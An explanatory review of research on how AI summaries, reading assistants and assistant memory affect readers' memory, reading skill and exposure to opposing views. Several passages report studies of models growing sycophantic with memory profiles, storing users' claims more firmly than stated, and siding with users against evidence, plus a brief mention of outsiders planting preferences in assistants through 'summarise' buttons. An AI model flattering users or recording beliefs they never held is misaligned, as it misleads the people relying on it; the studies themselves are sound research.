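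People who can look something up may also overestimate what they know. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some people search the internet to answer questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects. The people who had searched rated themselves higher. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding.

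*Information without knowledge*, a 2021 paper, measured learning rather than confidence. According to The Hechinger Report, some people searched online for information, while others simply read the same information on a screen. Those who simply read it learned more. The researchers think people store less in their own memory once they have seen that they can reliably find something with Google.

Melumad and Yun's participants, by contrast, learned more deeply from web pages than from AI summaries. But they had several pages to compare and combine, whereas the searchers in the 2021 study ended up with the same material as everyone else. The results may differ because people learn little from finding information but a lot from working out how several sources fit together.

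A linking tool could produce the same false confidence. If it always finds the manager's complaint when a paper mentions recruits, our reader may feel that she knows her notes well. But if someone in a meeting asked why she opposed letting staff choose their own days, she would find that she couldn't answer without a screen.

### Reading without GPT-5 after reading with it

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people lose an AI assistant partway through a task. For their reading experiment, they gave 201 people in the United States practice questions for the SAT, a college entrance exam. Everyone first answered one simple question alone. Then 104 people answered five questions with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, while the other 97 had a sidebar of general test-taking tips. Finally, both sidebars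 disappeared and everyone answered three more questions alone.

People could skip any question. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passage in that time. They left out 33 people who failed an attention check or got the first question wrong, which left 85 in the GPT-5 group and 83 in the other.

The same paper reports two experiments with fractions, in which people could use GPT-5 on 11 or 12 problems and then worked on three without it. In all three experiments, the people who had used GPT-5 did worse on the final questions.

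| Experiment | Solved alone, after GPT-5 | Solved alone, never had GPT-5 | Skipped, after GPT-5 | Skipped, never had GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |
| Fractions, first (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

In the reading experiment, people who had used GPT-5 skipped more questions, which explains part of the gap in scores. They also seem to have done worse on the questions they attempted. Assuming skipped questions were scored as unsolved, they answered about 83% of attempted questions correctly, compared with about 90% for the others.

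However, the skipping result may depend on very few people. The GPT-5 group was given 255 final questions in total, so 8% is about 20 skips. Seven people who each skipped all three of their questions could account for that.

The screening in the first fractions experiment was also flawed. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers. The GPT-5 group may therefore have kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, which screened everyone before they had any help, the gap in scores was 6 percentage points instead of 17, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The reading experiment also screened people without help, but with a single question, which is a crude measure of reading ability.

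How people used GPT-5 seemed to matter. In the second fractions experiment, 61% said they mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had GPT-5. The few who ignored it solved 89%. People chose how to use it, so these differences may reflect who they were. The groups had similar scores before GPT-5 became available, but someone who asks for answers may also care less about finishing a dull online task.

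Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. An assistant that answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they can do. Simpler explanations are possible too. The comparison group had just practised on five questions without help, and some of the others may have been annoyed at losing a useful tool.

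The most important limitation is that the whole reading experiment took only about 13 minutes, and people answered the final questions immediately after losing access to GPT-5. That is too little time for anyone to forget how to read. Liu and colleagues say they can't tell whether the effect would disappear within an hour or grow with daily use. The final questions also used new passages, so they didn't test how much people remembered of the passages they had read with help.

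The experiment is most relevant to our reader when she moves from an easy way of reading to a hard one. If she has just had five papers summarised and then opens a sixth on a train with no internet connection, she may put it down sooner than she otherwise would. Whether she would also read less well after two years of summaries is a separate question.

### Skills and basic abilities

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a review that Risko co-wrote, distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. A skill, such as doing arithmetic or flying a plane, comes from practice. Basic abilities, such as paying attention or holding several things in mind, support every skill. The review concludes that handing a task over completely to AI will hinder people's learning of the skill or cause the skill to decay, but that basic abilities may be safer.

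Some evidence on learning comes from high school students who practised a new mathematical concept. Students with an AI tool that would solve the problems for them did better during practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test taken without AI. Students with a tutoring version, designed to ask questions instead of giving answers, did no worse on that test than students who had practised without AI.

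The evidence on skill decay comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before they got an AI detection tool, they found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool, a fall of about a fifth. But the study didn't compare them with doctors who never had the tool, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from following an argument.

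Cash and colleagues are more optimistic about basic abilities because these are hard to change. People who train on a memory task get better at that task, but they rarely improve at thinking in general. This evidence is only indirect, since an ability that is hard to improve could still be easy to damage. They also note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open whether years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could change these abilities too.

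Close reading is a skill in this sense. To notice the half-sentence on page nineteen, our reader has to know that results often have limits and where papers tend to mention them, which she learned by reading a lot of papers. If a tool found these limits for her for several years, she might get slower at finding them or stop thinking to look. A student who had always used summaries might never learn how to find them. Cash and colleagues list how a person's starting skill level affects later decay as an open question, so it isn't clear how well her experience would protect her.

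No experiment has followed readers long enough to show how AI tools affect their memory and reading skill. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers more than 500 studies but describes the work on generative AI as only just beginning. For now, the prediction that heavy users of summaries will become worse readers is based on research on other skills.

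### A notebook as part of the mind

Most of these experiments measure memory by taking the tool away. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason to question this method in 1998, when they proposed that a person's mind can extend beyond the brain. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* describes their idea of the mind as a hybrid system that includes the tools people think with. On this view, testing our reader without her notes is a bit like testing her without part of her memory.

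Clark and Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. A woman called Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto, because his notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her.

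They did not think that every book or website is part of its user's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets certain conditions:

- He always has it with him and regularly relies on it.
- He can get the information out easily.
- He trusts what it says without stopping to check.
- He accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They were less sure about the last condition, since people can also acquire ordinary beliefs without consciously accepting them.

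Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always used tools to think and that AI is another such tool, although people will have to get better at judging when to trust it. If he is right, remembering less without a tool is not necessarily a loss. Our reader can't recite her several hundred notes, but she understands remote work better because she has them.

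Her own notes nearly meet all four conditions, because she wrote them, can search them on her phone, and believes what they say. An assistant's persistent memory meets them less well. It is there whenever she opens the assistant, but she may not be able to see everything it contains. It may also fail the fourth condition, because a model may have stored her tentative view on fixed office days as a firm belief that she never accepted.

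One could reply that human memories also change. Our reader might forget on her own that she had doubts, and we would still call the memory hers. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the fourth condition, so perhaps an assistant doesn't need to meet it.

But without the fourth condition, the assistant's memory could count as part of her mind, and a program that revised it overnight could change her beliefs without giving her any reason to change them. It seems more natural to say that the assistant would then have a false record of her opinion. This is a good reason to keep the condition, at least for a memory that someone else's software can edit.

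Meeting the third condition can also be dangerous, because a person who trusts a record without checking it won't notice when it changes. Risko, Kelly and colleagues tested this in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (2019). In their study, 72 students typed lists of spoken words into a computer file, which they could consult when they had to write the words down. During the fourth list, a researcher secretly added a word to the file while the students were busy with another task.

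All 72 students copied out the word that the researchers had added to the list. Most didn't mention it when asked whether anything had stood out. Even after the researchers said they might have added a word, only 28% picked the right one when it was in the middle of the list, and 53% when it was at the top.

In a second experiment, 40 students then took a memory test without the file and often misremembered the added word as part of the original list. They identified it as an original word 60% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 66% for words that really had been on the list. The figure for completely new words was about 2.5%.

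While they still had the file, students in the second experiment had some doubts about the added word, rating their confidence in it at 50% on average, compared with 85% for the real words. They had no reason to suspect a trick, and a random word is hard to spot on a list of unrelated words. But our reader would probably notice if her assistant recorded that she thought offices should be abolished.

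A slightly firmer version of her own opinion would be much harder to catch. If she read several times that she believes fixed office days help recruits, she might come to remember having believed it all along. An assistant could avoid this by keeping her original sentence and asking her before changing the entry. She would then have accepted each new version herself, so the entry would meet the fourth condition.

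## Does a tool that knows a reader's past views narrow what the reader takes in?

Even an accurate record of our reader's opinions could change what she gets from a new paper, because a tool can use it to select which parts to show her. Suppose she favours remote work in most of her older notes, and began to doubt it for new staff only after hearing the manager's complaint last spring.

### How a record of interests can feed itself

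The hybrid paper's finding on recruits favours office days, while its finding on resignations favours remote work. A tool could narrow her reading of it in three steps:

1. It picks the passages that best match her notes. Since most of them favour remote work, the pages on resignations come first, and the pages on recruits come lower down or not at all.
2. It describes those passages in terms she has used before, perhaps as "more evidence that office rules drive good people away". The paper makes no such general claim.
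3. It stores the result. She opens the passage and asks a question about it, so the tool records a stronger interest in resignations and uses that when she opens the next paper.

Storing a reader's notes doesn't by itself narrow what she takes in. Suppose 60 of her 100 notes favour remote work, and each month she saves ten of the passages the tool shows her. If six of those ten favour remote work, the share stays at 60%. But a tool that shows only the best matches may favour the majority view more heavily than her notes do. If eight of the ten passages she saved each month favoured remote work, then after a year 156 of her 220 notes would, or 71%. She would seem to have grown more convinced, though she had only saved what the tool showed her.

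Nobody appears to have followed readers through this whole loop, but researchers have tested parts of it.

### Tunnel vision

Google lists "tunnel vision" among the known faults of Gemini's Personal Intelligence, which can select too narrowly based on what it knows about a user. In one of Venkatachary's examples, someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up asks which socks to buy, and the model considers only running socks. After finding an email about a user's job, the model may keep mentioning that they are a software engineer.

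Researchers call it over-personalisation when a tool uses information about a user where it doesn't belong, or so heavily that it distorts the answer. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, with and without memory, on 1,700 questions based on long conversations involving 20 people. Adding memory lowered the overall scores by 26% to 61%.

Some of that drop was inevitable, because a model with no memory has no stored details about the user, such as hobbies, to mention. On questions unrelated to the user, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it, depending on the memory system. The systems usually returned some memories even when none were relevant, and the models then used them. A plain search of past conversations did less harm overall than systems that wrote profiles.

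In another test, closer to our reader's problem, Hu and colleagues asked different questions related to one of a person's interests and measured how much the answers varied. GPT-4o mini's score for variety fell from 72 without memory to between 54 and 63 with it. If our reader asked about office rents, then training, then meetings, she might get three answers that all came back to commuting. The researchers compared only the wording of the answers, though, and didn't test what anyone learned from them.

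*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories from one part of a person's life affected answers about another. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. These rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers had a program search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any of three answers went wrong.

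Organising memories by topic helps a little. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorted the memories under headings such as health, work and family before giving them to seven models. This cut failures on the same test by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and the models used helpful memories slightly more often. Giving the models only memories that closely matched the question reduced failures from irrelevant memories much more, from 56% to 24%. But it also removed useful memories, so failures to use a helpful memory rose from 23% to 71%.

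### Does memory make a model more agreeable?

A tool can also show our reader the right passage and then tell her what she wants to hear about it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations to test whether remembering a user makes a chatbot more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would, making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers had a model condense each student's chats into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without the profiles. The conflicts came from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, so an answer that found no fault with that person counted as too agreeable.

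| Model | Too agreeable, with no record of the user | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise the answer, which came with the profiles, contributed more to these increases than the details about the student did. Three of the models also became more agreeable after reading unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student.

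In a test from the same study that bears more directly on reading, two models explained policies on ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, once with a student's full chat history and once without. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference. But the more accurately a model could guess a student's politics, the closer its explanations came to the student's views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A tool that knew our reader's views well might likewise lean towards them when explaining the hybrid paper.

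Stored beliefs can also make answers less accurate. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual questions paired with a memory that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the questions correctly without memory and 56% to 63% with it, depending on the memory system.

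In *PersistBench*, the median model wrongly followed a stored belief on about 97% of the items designed to test this, although the researchers had again searched for items that would make models fail. Hannoon and colleagues' headings reduced failures only from 96.5% to about 95%. A heading may show a model that a memory about health is irrelevant to a question about work, but it doesn't indicate whether a belief filed under the right heading is false.

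Our reader's change of mind adds another difficulty because her older notes conflict with her newer ones. Xiang and colleagues tested this with users who had changed a preference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the current preference 78% of the time when it could read the whole conversation, but only 57% with the memory system mem0 and 51% with another, LightMem. With several other memory systems, it did about as well as with the full conversation.

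### When the model saves the claim itself

In most of these tests, researchers supplied the memories, but Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, let the assistant decide what to save. In one of their 1,600 tasks, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and that people should catalogue everything, a method the user calls "Sentimental Archiving". The assistant saves this as a preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a guide for clients with cluttered rooms without mentioning the method, and the assistant still recommends cataloguing every item.

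Across 16 models and two assistant programs, later answers relied on a user's earlier claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved the claim and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. Newer models relied on the claim much less often, but saving it still made them more likely to do so.

| Models from four companies | Relied on the claim after saving it | Relied on it without saving it |
|---|---|---|
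| Previous versions | 75.9% | 47.3% |
| Latest versions, including GPT-6 Sol | 40.8% | 16.8% |

The assistants may have saved claims they were already likely to accept, which would exaggerate the effect. But the gap was still 28 points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. In a separate test with one model, firmly telling the assistant not to save such claims reduced later reliance on them from about 36% to 30%.

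In 38.8% of runs, the assistant also stored the claim with more authority than the user had given it. This could drive the loop described above, since the assistant would compare the next paper with a firmer view than our reader holds. But the two programs saved passing opinions in only 23% and 7% of runs, so they would usually have dropped a remark she typed once. They would more likely have kept something she presented as a note to save.

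Retracting a claim in conversation helped less than asking the assistant to correct its note. With one of the programs, retracting the claim reduced reliance on it from 36.3% to 33.6%, while asking the assistant to edit or delete the note reduced it to 30.3%. So if our reader tells her assistant that she has changed her mind about recruits, she should also check that the old entry is gone.

### Readers who look for agreement

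People favoured information that agreed with their views long before assistants had memories, a tendency psychologists call selective exposure. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether AI search makes it worse. In their first experiment, 115 Americans researched health care, student debt or cities that limit cooperation with immigration authorities. Some used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot, and both tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents.

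Among people who used the search page, queries that favoured their existing view outnumbered queries against it by only 1.5 percentage points. Among chatbot users, the gap was 15 to 16 points. Chatbot users also typed longer and more opinionated requests, including one for "the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities". Afterwards, they showed a stronger preference for an article that agreed with them. But their stated opinions hadn't changed significantly, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of the search users.

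The second experiment is the best evidence on how a tool that knows readers' views might affect them. The researchers asked people for their opinion, then gave them a chatbot that was biased towards that opinion, biased against it, or neutral. The study covered 223 people, including the chatbot users from the first experiment.

| Chatbot | Lead of agreeing queries over opposing ones | Lead of agreeing arguments over opposing ones in essays |
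|---|---|---|
| Shared the person's view | 43 points | 52 points |
| Neutral | 16 points | 35 points |
| Opposed the person's view | 12 points | 16 points |

A chatbot that agreed with people's views clearly led them to ask more one-sided questions. One that opposed their views had almost no effect on their questions, though it may have made their essays more balanced. The researchers deliberately biased the chatbots and gave them one-sided documents, and memory might bias a real assistant much less. The sessions were also short, averaging fewer than four queries, so they can't show whether people's views would narrow over months.

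Later experiments have found that one-sided AI summaries can shift people's attitudes, but those summaries weren't based on a record of each person's views. Newer research on AI memory mostly measures how memory changes a model's answers, not how those answers affect readers.

People who used the ordinary search page also favored articles that agreed with them, opening an average of 4.5 that did and 3.3 that didn't. Our reader would filter the hybrid paper even without a tool. For example, she might turn straight to the pages on resignations because she has written about commuting. To blame a tool for narrowing her reading, we would have to show that it left out more than she would have skipped herself.

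### Using the record to find disagreement

The same memory can also broaden what our reader takes in. A tool can use its record of her views to find the parts of a new paper that count against them. A general summary can't do this, because it doesn't depend on what she thinks.

The contradiction checks in Andrej Karpathy's model-written wiki are a version of this idea. Karpathy adds that models are good at suggesting further questions and new sources, which could take a reader beyond her own collection. One commenter on the proposal has the model sort contradictions into three grades: soft, hard, and "scope-mismatch", where two claims seem to conflict but cover different things. The last grade would suit the hybrid paper. Our reader could keep both its result for recent recruits and an old note that experienced staff work well from home, since the two needn't contradict each other.

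The tool still has to find the conflict, and a similarity search can miss it, as with the note about quiet starters. A request for opposing evidence might therefore return only the conflicts that are easiest to match.

The closest test of such a request is in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026). Models searched small collections of invented documents for facts such as who wrote a fictional set of tables. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check. This lowered accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 15 to 42 points for five other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

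The models failed at different stages. GPT-5.6 Luna often didn't find the opposing documents, partly because it put the suggested name in its searches. Qwen3-Next often found them but didn't open them. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened one, but still seemed to side with the user in 45% of the cases where it did.

Xiao and Yu then told some models to search for evidence against their leading answer before replying. Accuracy rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and by 30 points for GLM-5, but fell by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, even though it opened opposing documents more often. A model that finds contrary evidence may still explain it away. Showing the reader the passage itself gives her some protection, because she can disagree with the model's account of it.

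A general warning about memory can make an assistant worse at personalising. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only where appropriate, its score on handling conflicts between memory and evidence rose by 32 points if it had the full conversation, but its scores on tasks that called for personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores with all four kinds of memory they tried. For our reader, asking specifically for passages that challenge her view of remote work seems more promising than telling the assistant to be careful.

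No study appears to have tested this with people and their own notes. Xiao and Yu's documents were only about 18 words long, each question had one right answer, and no human read the results. Finding a contradiction also doesn't guarantee that a reader will take it seriously. In Sharma and colleagues' first experiment, people rated their trust in the article that agreed with them at 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the one that didn't. Our reader might look at the passage on recruits, decide that the trial was badly designed, and go back to the page on resignations.

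### What the record reveals

A tool can challenge our reader's views only if it keeps a record of them, and that record can reveal more than she meant to tell it. Jain and colleagues used two models to infer each student's politics from two weeks of chats, which were mostly about coursework, writing and practical matters. GPT-4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

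A reading history may reveal even more, because people read about things they would never discuss with a chatbot. If our reader had saved five articles on working with chronic pain, someone who saw her library might conclude that she was ill. They could be wrong, since she might have saved them for a colleague. They might make similar guesses about her beliefs from her notes on trade unions or religious holidays at work.

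Google says it aims to keep Gemini from raising assumptions about a user's health unprompted, though Gemini will discuss the subject if asked. This limits what Gemini says but doesn't remove anything from the user's accounts. Google also says it doesn't train its models directly on a person's Gmail inbox or photo library. But according to Venkatachary, it does train on the person's prompts and Gemini's replies, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to produce those replies.

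An assistant might also reveal something about its user in a document meant for other people. In Mao and colleagues' study, an assistant put a user's private conviction into a guide for clients. If our reader asked for a summary of the hybrid paper to send round the office, the assistant might stress its relevance to people with chronic pain, and her colleagues might wonder why.

In 2026 Microsoft reported that outsiders had tried to plant lasting preferences in assistants through "summarise" buttons. An assistant could then store a preference that the reader had never expressed.

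## Which ways of using these tools keep the reader thinking?

In the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who asked GPT-5 for hints did better when they later worked alone than people who asked for answers. How a reader divides the work with a tool may matter just as much for reading. The best evidence comes from *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025), a trial in seven English secondary schools.

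### Taking notes or asking a chatbot

In 2024, Kreijkes and colleagues had 405 students aged 14 to 15 study two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. For one passage, every student had a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. For the other, some students took notes without the chatbot, while the rest had both the chatbot and a notepad. They didn't know they would be tested three days later. The researchers analysed the results of 344 students. Most of the others had missed all or part of the test.

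Students needed only a textbase to answer some questions, which covered facts stated in the passage. They needed a situation model for the others, which involved connecting facts from different paragraphs or adding background knowledge. Students also wrote down everything they could remember. In the table, the first three columns of results cover the 184 students who compared the chatbot with notes, and the last three cover the 160 who compared the chatbot alone with the chatbot and notes together.

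| Average score | Chatbot alone | Notes alone | Effect size | Chatbot alone | Chatbot and notes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (out of 20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 0.44 | 8.95 | 9.68 | 0.13 |
| Understanding (out of 12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 0.38 | 3.80 | 4.11 | 0.14 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 0.21 | 4.32 | 4.20 | −0.02 |

The effect size is the average difference between a student's two scores, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.44 would mean that about 67% of students remembered more facts with notes than with the chatbot. An effect of 0.13 would mean that about 55% remembered more with both than with the chatbot alone, so adding notes helped only slightly. It made no difference to free recall.

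The combination may have done so little because some students copied the chatbot's replies instead of writing their own notes. About a quarter of the students who had both tools produced notes that shared more than 70% of their three-word sequences with the chatbot's replies. For 16% of students, the overlap was above 90%.

Most students used the chatbot sensibly. Nearly half of the students' 4,929 requests were for more information or a deeper explanation, for example of why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. About 15% were for a summary, key points or something similar, and 12% were for help with a word or a difficult sentence. Only 39 were for study help, such as a quiz, and students questioned the chatbot's reliability in only six.

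The test gave students no credit for anything they learned about Mandela beyond the passage. The researchers acknowledge this in Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context* and suggest a tool that answers wider questions may be useful in ways they didn't measure.

Students' preferences didn't match their results. Of those who compared the chatbot with notes, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, and on average they rated the chatbot more helpful. Of those who compared the chatbot alone with the chatbot and notes together, half preferred using both and 16% preferred the chatbot alone. Half of the reasons students gave for preferring the chatbot alone were that it did the work for them.

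No group in the trial only read the passages, so it can't show whether the chatbot hindered the students or just helped them less than taking notes did. The students were also more used to taking notes than to using a chatbot, and a current model might do better than GPT-3.5, particularly with a text they found hard. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that students first use a chatbot to clear up difficulties and then take notes without it, or that designers block pasting into the notepad. They did not test either idea.

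### Who selects the text and who writes the note

Our reader could also let AI write margin notes on the hybrid paper. Joshi and Vogel (2026) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*. Adults read articles of about 500 words, made or received three notes on each, and answered six multiple-choice questions two hours later without the text.

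The first experiment compared a chat panel with notes attached to the text. The second compared letting the AI choose which passages to summarise with choosing them oneself. In the third, readers always chose the passage, but the note took one of six forms:

- a summary by the AI
- an AI summary with blanks to fill in
- an answer to the reader's own request
- a practice question for the reader to answer
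- the reader's own note, with feedback from the AI
- the reader's own note, with no AI

| What varied | Readers | Test score | Time | Sense of ownership (out of 100) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the notes appear | 26 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | In the margin |
| Who selects the text | 30 | No significant difference | 39 seconds longer when readers selected it | 50 when readers selected it, 7 when the AI did | Selecting it oneself |
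| Who writes the note | 32 | No significant difference | AI summaries and fill-in-the-blank notes were fastest | 24 for AI summaries, 100 for notes written without AI | Fill-in-the-blank notes |

In the third experiment, the typical reader got four questions right with AI summaries and five with every other kind of note, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Joshi and Vogel were surprised not to find more. They tried again with a 24-hour gap before the test, and with harder texts and a 12-point test, but found no significant differences.

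Joshi and Vogel's experiments had about 30 people each and could easily have missed effects of the size Kreijkes and colleagues found, so this result may not contradict the English trial. Joshi and Vogel also paid a bonus for high test scores, which gave their readers a reason to concentrate whichever tool they used. Knowing about a memory test in advance likewise reduced the harm from offloading in Grinschgl's picture-copying experiments. Who writes a note may matter less if the reader already intends to remember the text.

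A better argument for selecting the text oneself is that the AI tended to attach its notes near the beginning of the article, while readers spread theirs more evenly. An AI that placed notes on the hybrid paper this way would be less likely to put one beside the half-sentence on page nineteen. One participant also said that having to choose a passage meant reading the document.

### Tools that ask the questions

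A tool can also give readers questions to answer. An early example is ReaderQuizzer (Richards, 2023), a student project at New York University Abu Dhabi. It sends each page of a paper to GPT-3.5 and shows one to ten questions beside the page. Readers can choose questions about what the page says or broader ones, such as what the weaknesses of its argument are, and can click to see the answers.

Sixteen undergraduates tried the question-and-answer program on readings of their own. They liked it, but only seven completed the survey about its usefulness, only five rated individual questions, and nobody took a comprehension test. Some used it in a way that defeated its purpose. One student estimated that only two or three pages of a typical ten-page paper were relevant to their research, and liked that the questions and answers pointed these out, in effect using the quiz as a summary. Another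 student tried the program on a paper she had written and found a gap to fill when it replied that the paper didn't answer one of the questions.

Newer tools build questions into the text. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025) presents Learn Your Way, which generates multiple-choice questions about passages and a quiz of five to ten questions for each section. The questions about passages appear only if the learner clicks a question mark, so a hurried reader can skip them.

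Some evidence suggests that AI-written practice questions help people remember. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (An, 2025) compared two weeks of teaching in data science courses. Students averaged 89% for the week in which they practised with AI-written questions and 73% for a week without them, but one week's material may have been easier. According to An, the questions vary in quality, so teachers have to check and correct them first. Joshi and Vogel found that their own practice questions made no clear difference, but they cite two other tools, ChatPRCS and CoAsker, whose questions raised comprehension scores.

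Our reader has no teacher to check the model's questions. If the model missed the limitation on page nineteen, it might generate a question about what the trial found and mark "Fixed office days help staff learn" as correct. She could write her own question instead, such as "Which staff does this result cover?", but only if she had noticed the limitation.

### Help that arrives late

Another way to keep readers thinking is to delay their access to the tool. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven short documents about a town with contaminated water. Participants had to decide whether the city should accept an offer from the company responsible, and defend the decision in an essay. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot that could draw on all seven documents was available for the first third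 of the time, the last third, throughout or never.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for errors and repetition. Afterwards, people summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
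|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes tended to do better if they began alone. This reversal was highly significant overall, but the differences between individual essay scores at 30 minutes were not. For recall, the only clear difference was between people who had the chatbot throughout and people who never had it.

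Late help also made essays more balanced. Among people with 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but the gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was smaller (3.42 versus 4.41). Eight of them had argued only against the offer before they got the chatbot. On average, these eight then added about two arguments for it that the chatbot had also raised. Our reader might also form her own view of the hybrid paper first, then use a tool to look for anything she had left out.

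In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that would write text only after the user had made a start, because a fixed delay doesn't ensure that people think while they wait. The 398 participants wrote essays on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had an ordinary chatbot, and another had no AI. A third group began with a tutoring chatbot and could switch to the ordinary one once their draft contained a position and an argument for it. A fourth group, recruited later, could make the same switch after a delay matched to that of someone in the third group, whether or not they had written anything.

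Text copied from the AI made up 47% of the average essay when people used the ordinary chatbot, 27% when they had to take a position first, and 25% when they only had to wait. Requiring a position therefore didn't reduce copying any more than a wait did. People who had to take a position did send more requests (7.7 on average, against 5.4 for those who waited), and they later checked AI-written passages for errors more quickly, with similar accuracy. They spent longer on the essay than people with the ordinary chatbot, but total time didn't differ significantly because they finished the later task sooner.

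Su and colleagues studied writing and error-spotting, not memory for a text, but their rule is easy to apply to reading. Our reader could decide to write down what she thinks the hybrid paper shows, and why, before she asks a tool about it.

### Readwise and the review of old highlights

Readwise says its AI features aim to "enhance reading, rather than substituting for the reading experience itself". Homsi repeats this aim in the August 2026 update that opened the whole library to Ghostreader. *Evaluating Epistemic Guardrails in AI Reading Assistants* (2026) offers a way to judge such a promise by checking whether a tool starts by orienting readers instead of giving them conclusions, keeps its explanations visibly tied to the text, leaves contestable passages open, and resists requests for shortcuts.

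Readwise does well on the second question, since its answers link to the passages they draw on. On phones, readers can also long-press a word for a definition that fits the context, so they can stay on the page, as with margin notes. A related feature gathers an author's uses of a term and works out what the author means by it. Homsi recommends it by quoting *How to Read a Book*, in which Mortimer Adler promises much better comprehension to readers who take the trouble to find a book's important words and identify their shifting meanings. The reader still picks the word, but the model does most of the other steps Adler recommended.

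The app lets users take shortcuts. One of its suggested requests is "Summarize everything I read this week", which could be a useful review if the user had read the documents and tried to recall them before seeing the summary. But nothing in the update suggests that Ghostreader would block summaries of documents the user hadn't opened, or prompt users for their own view first.

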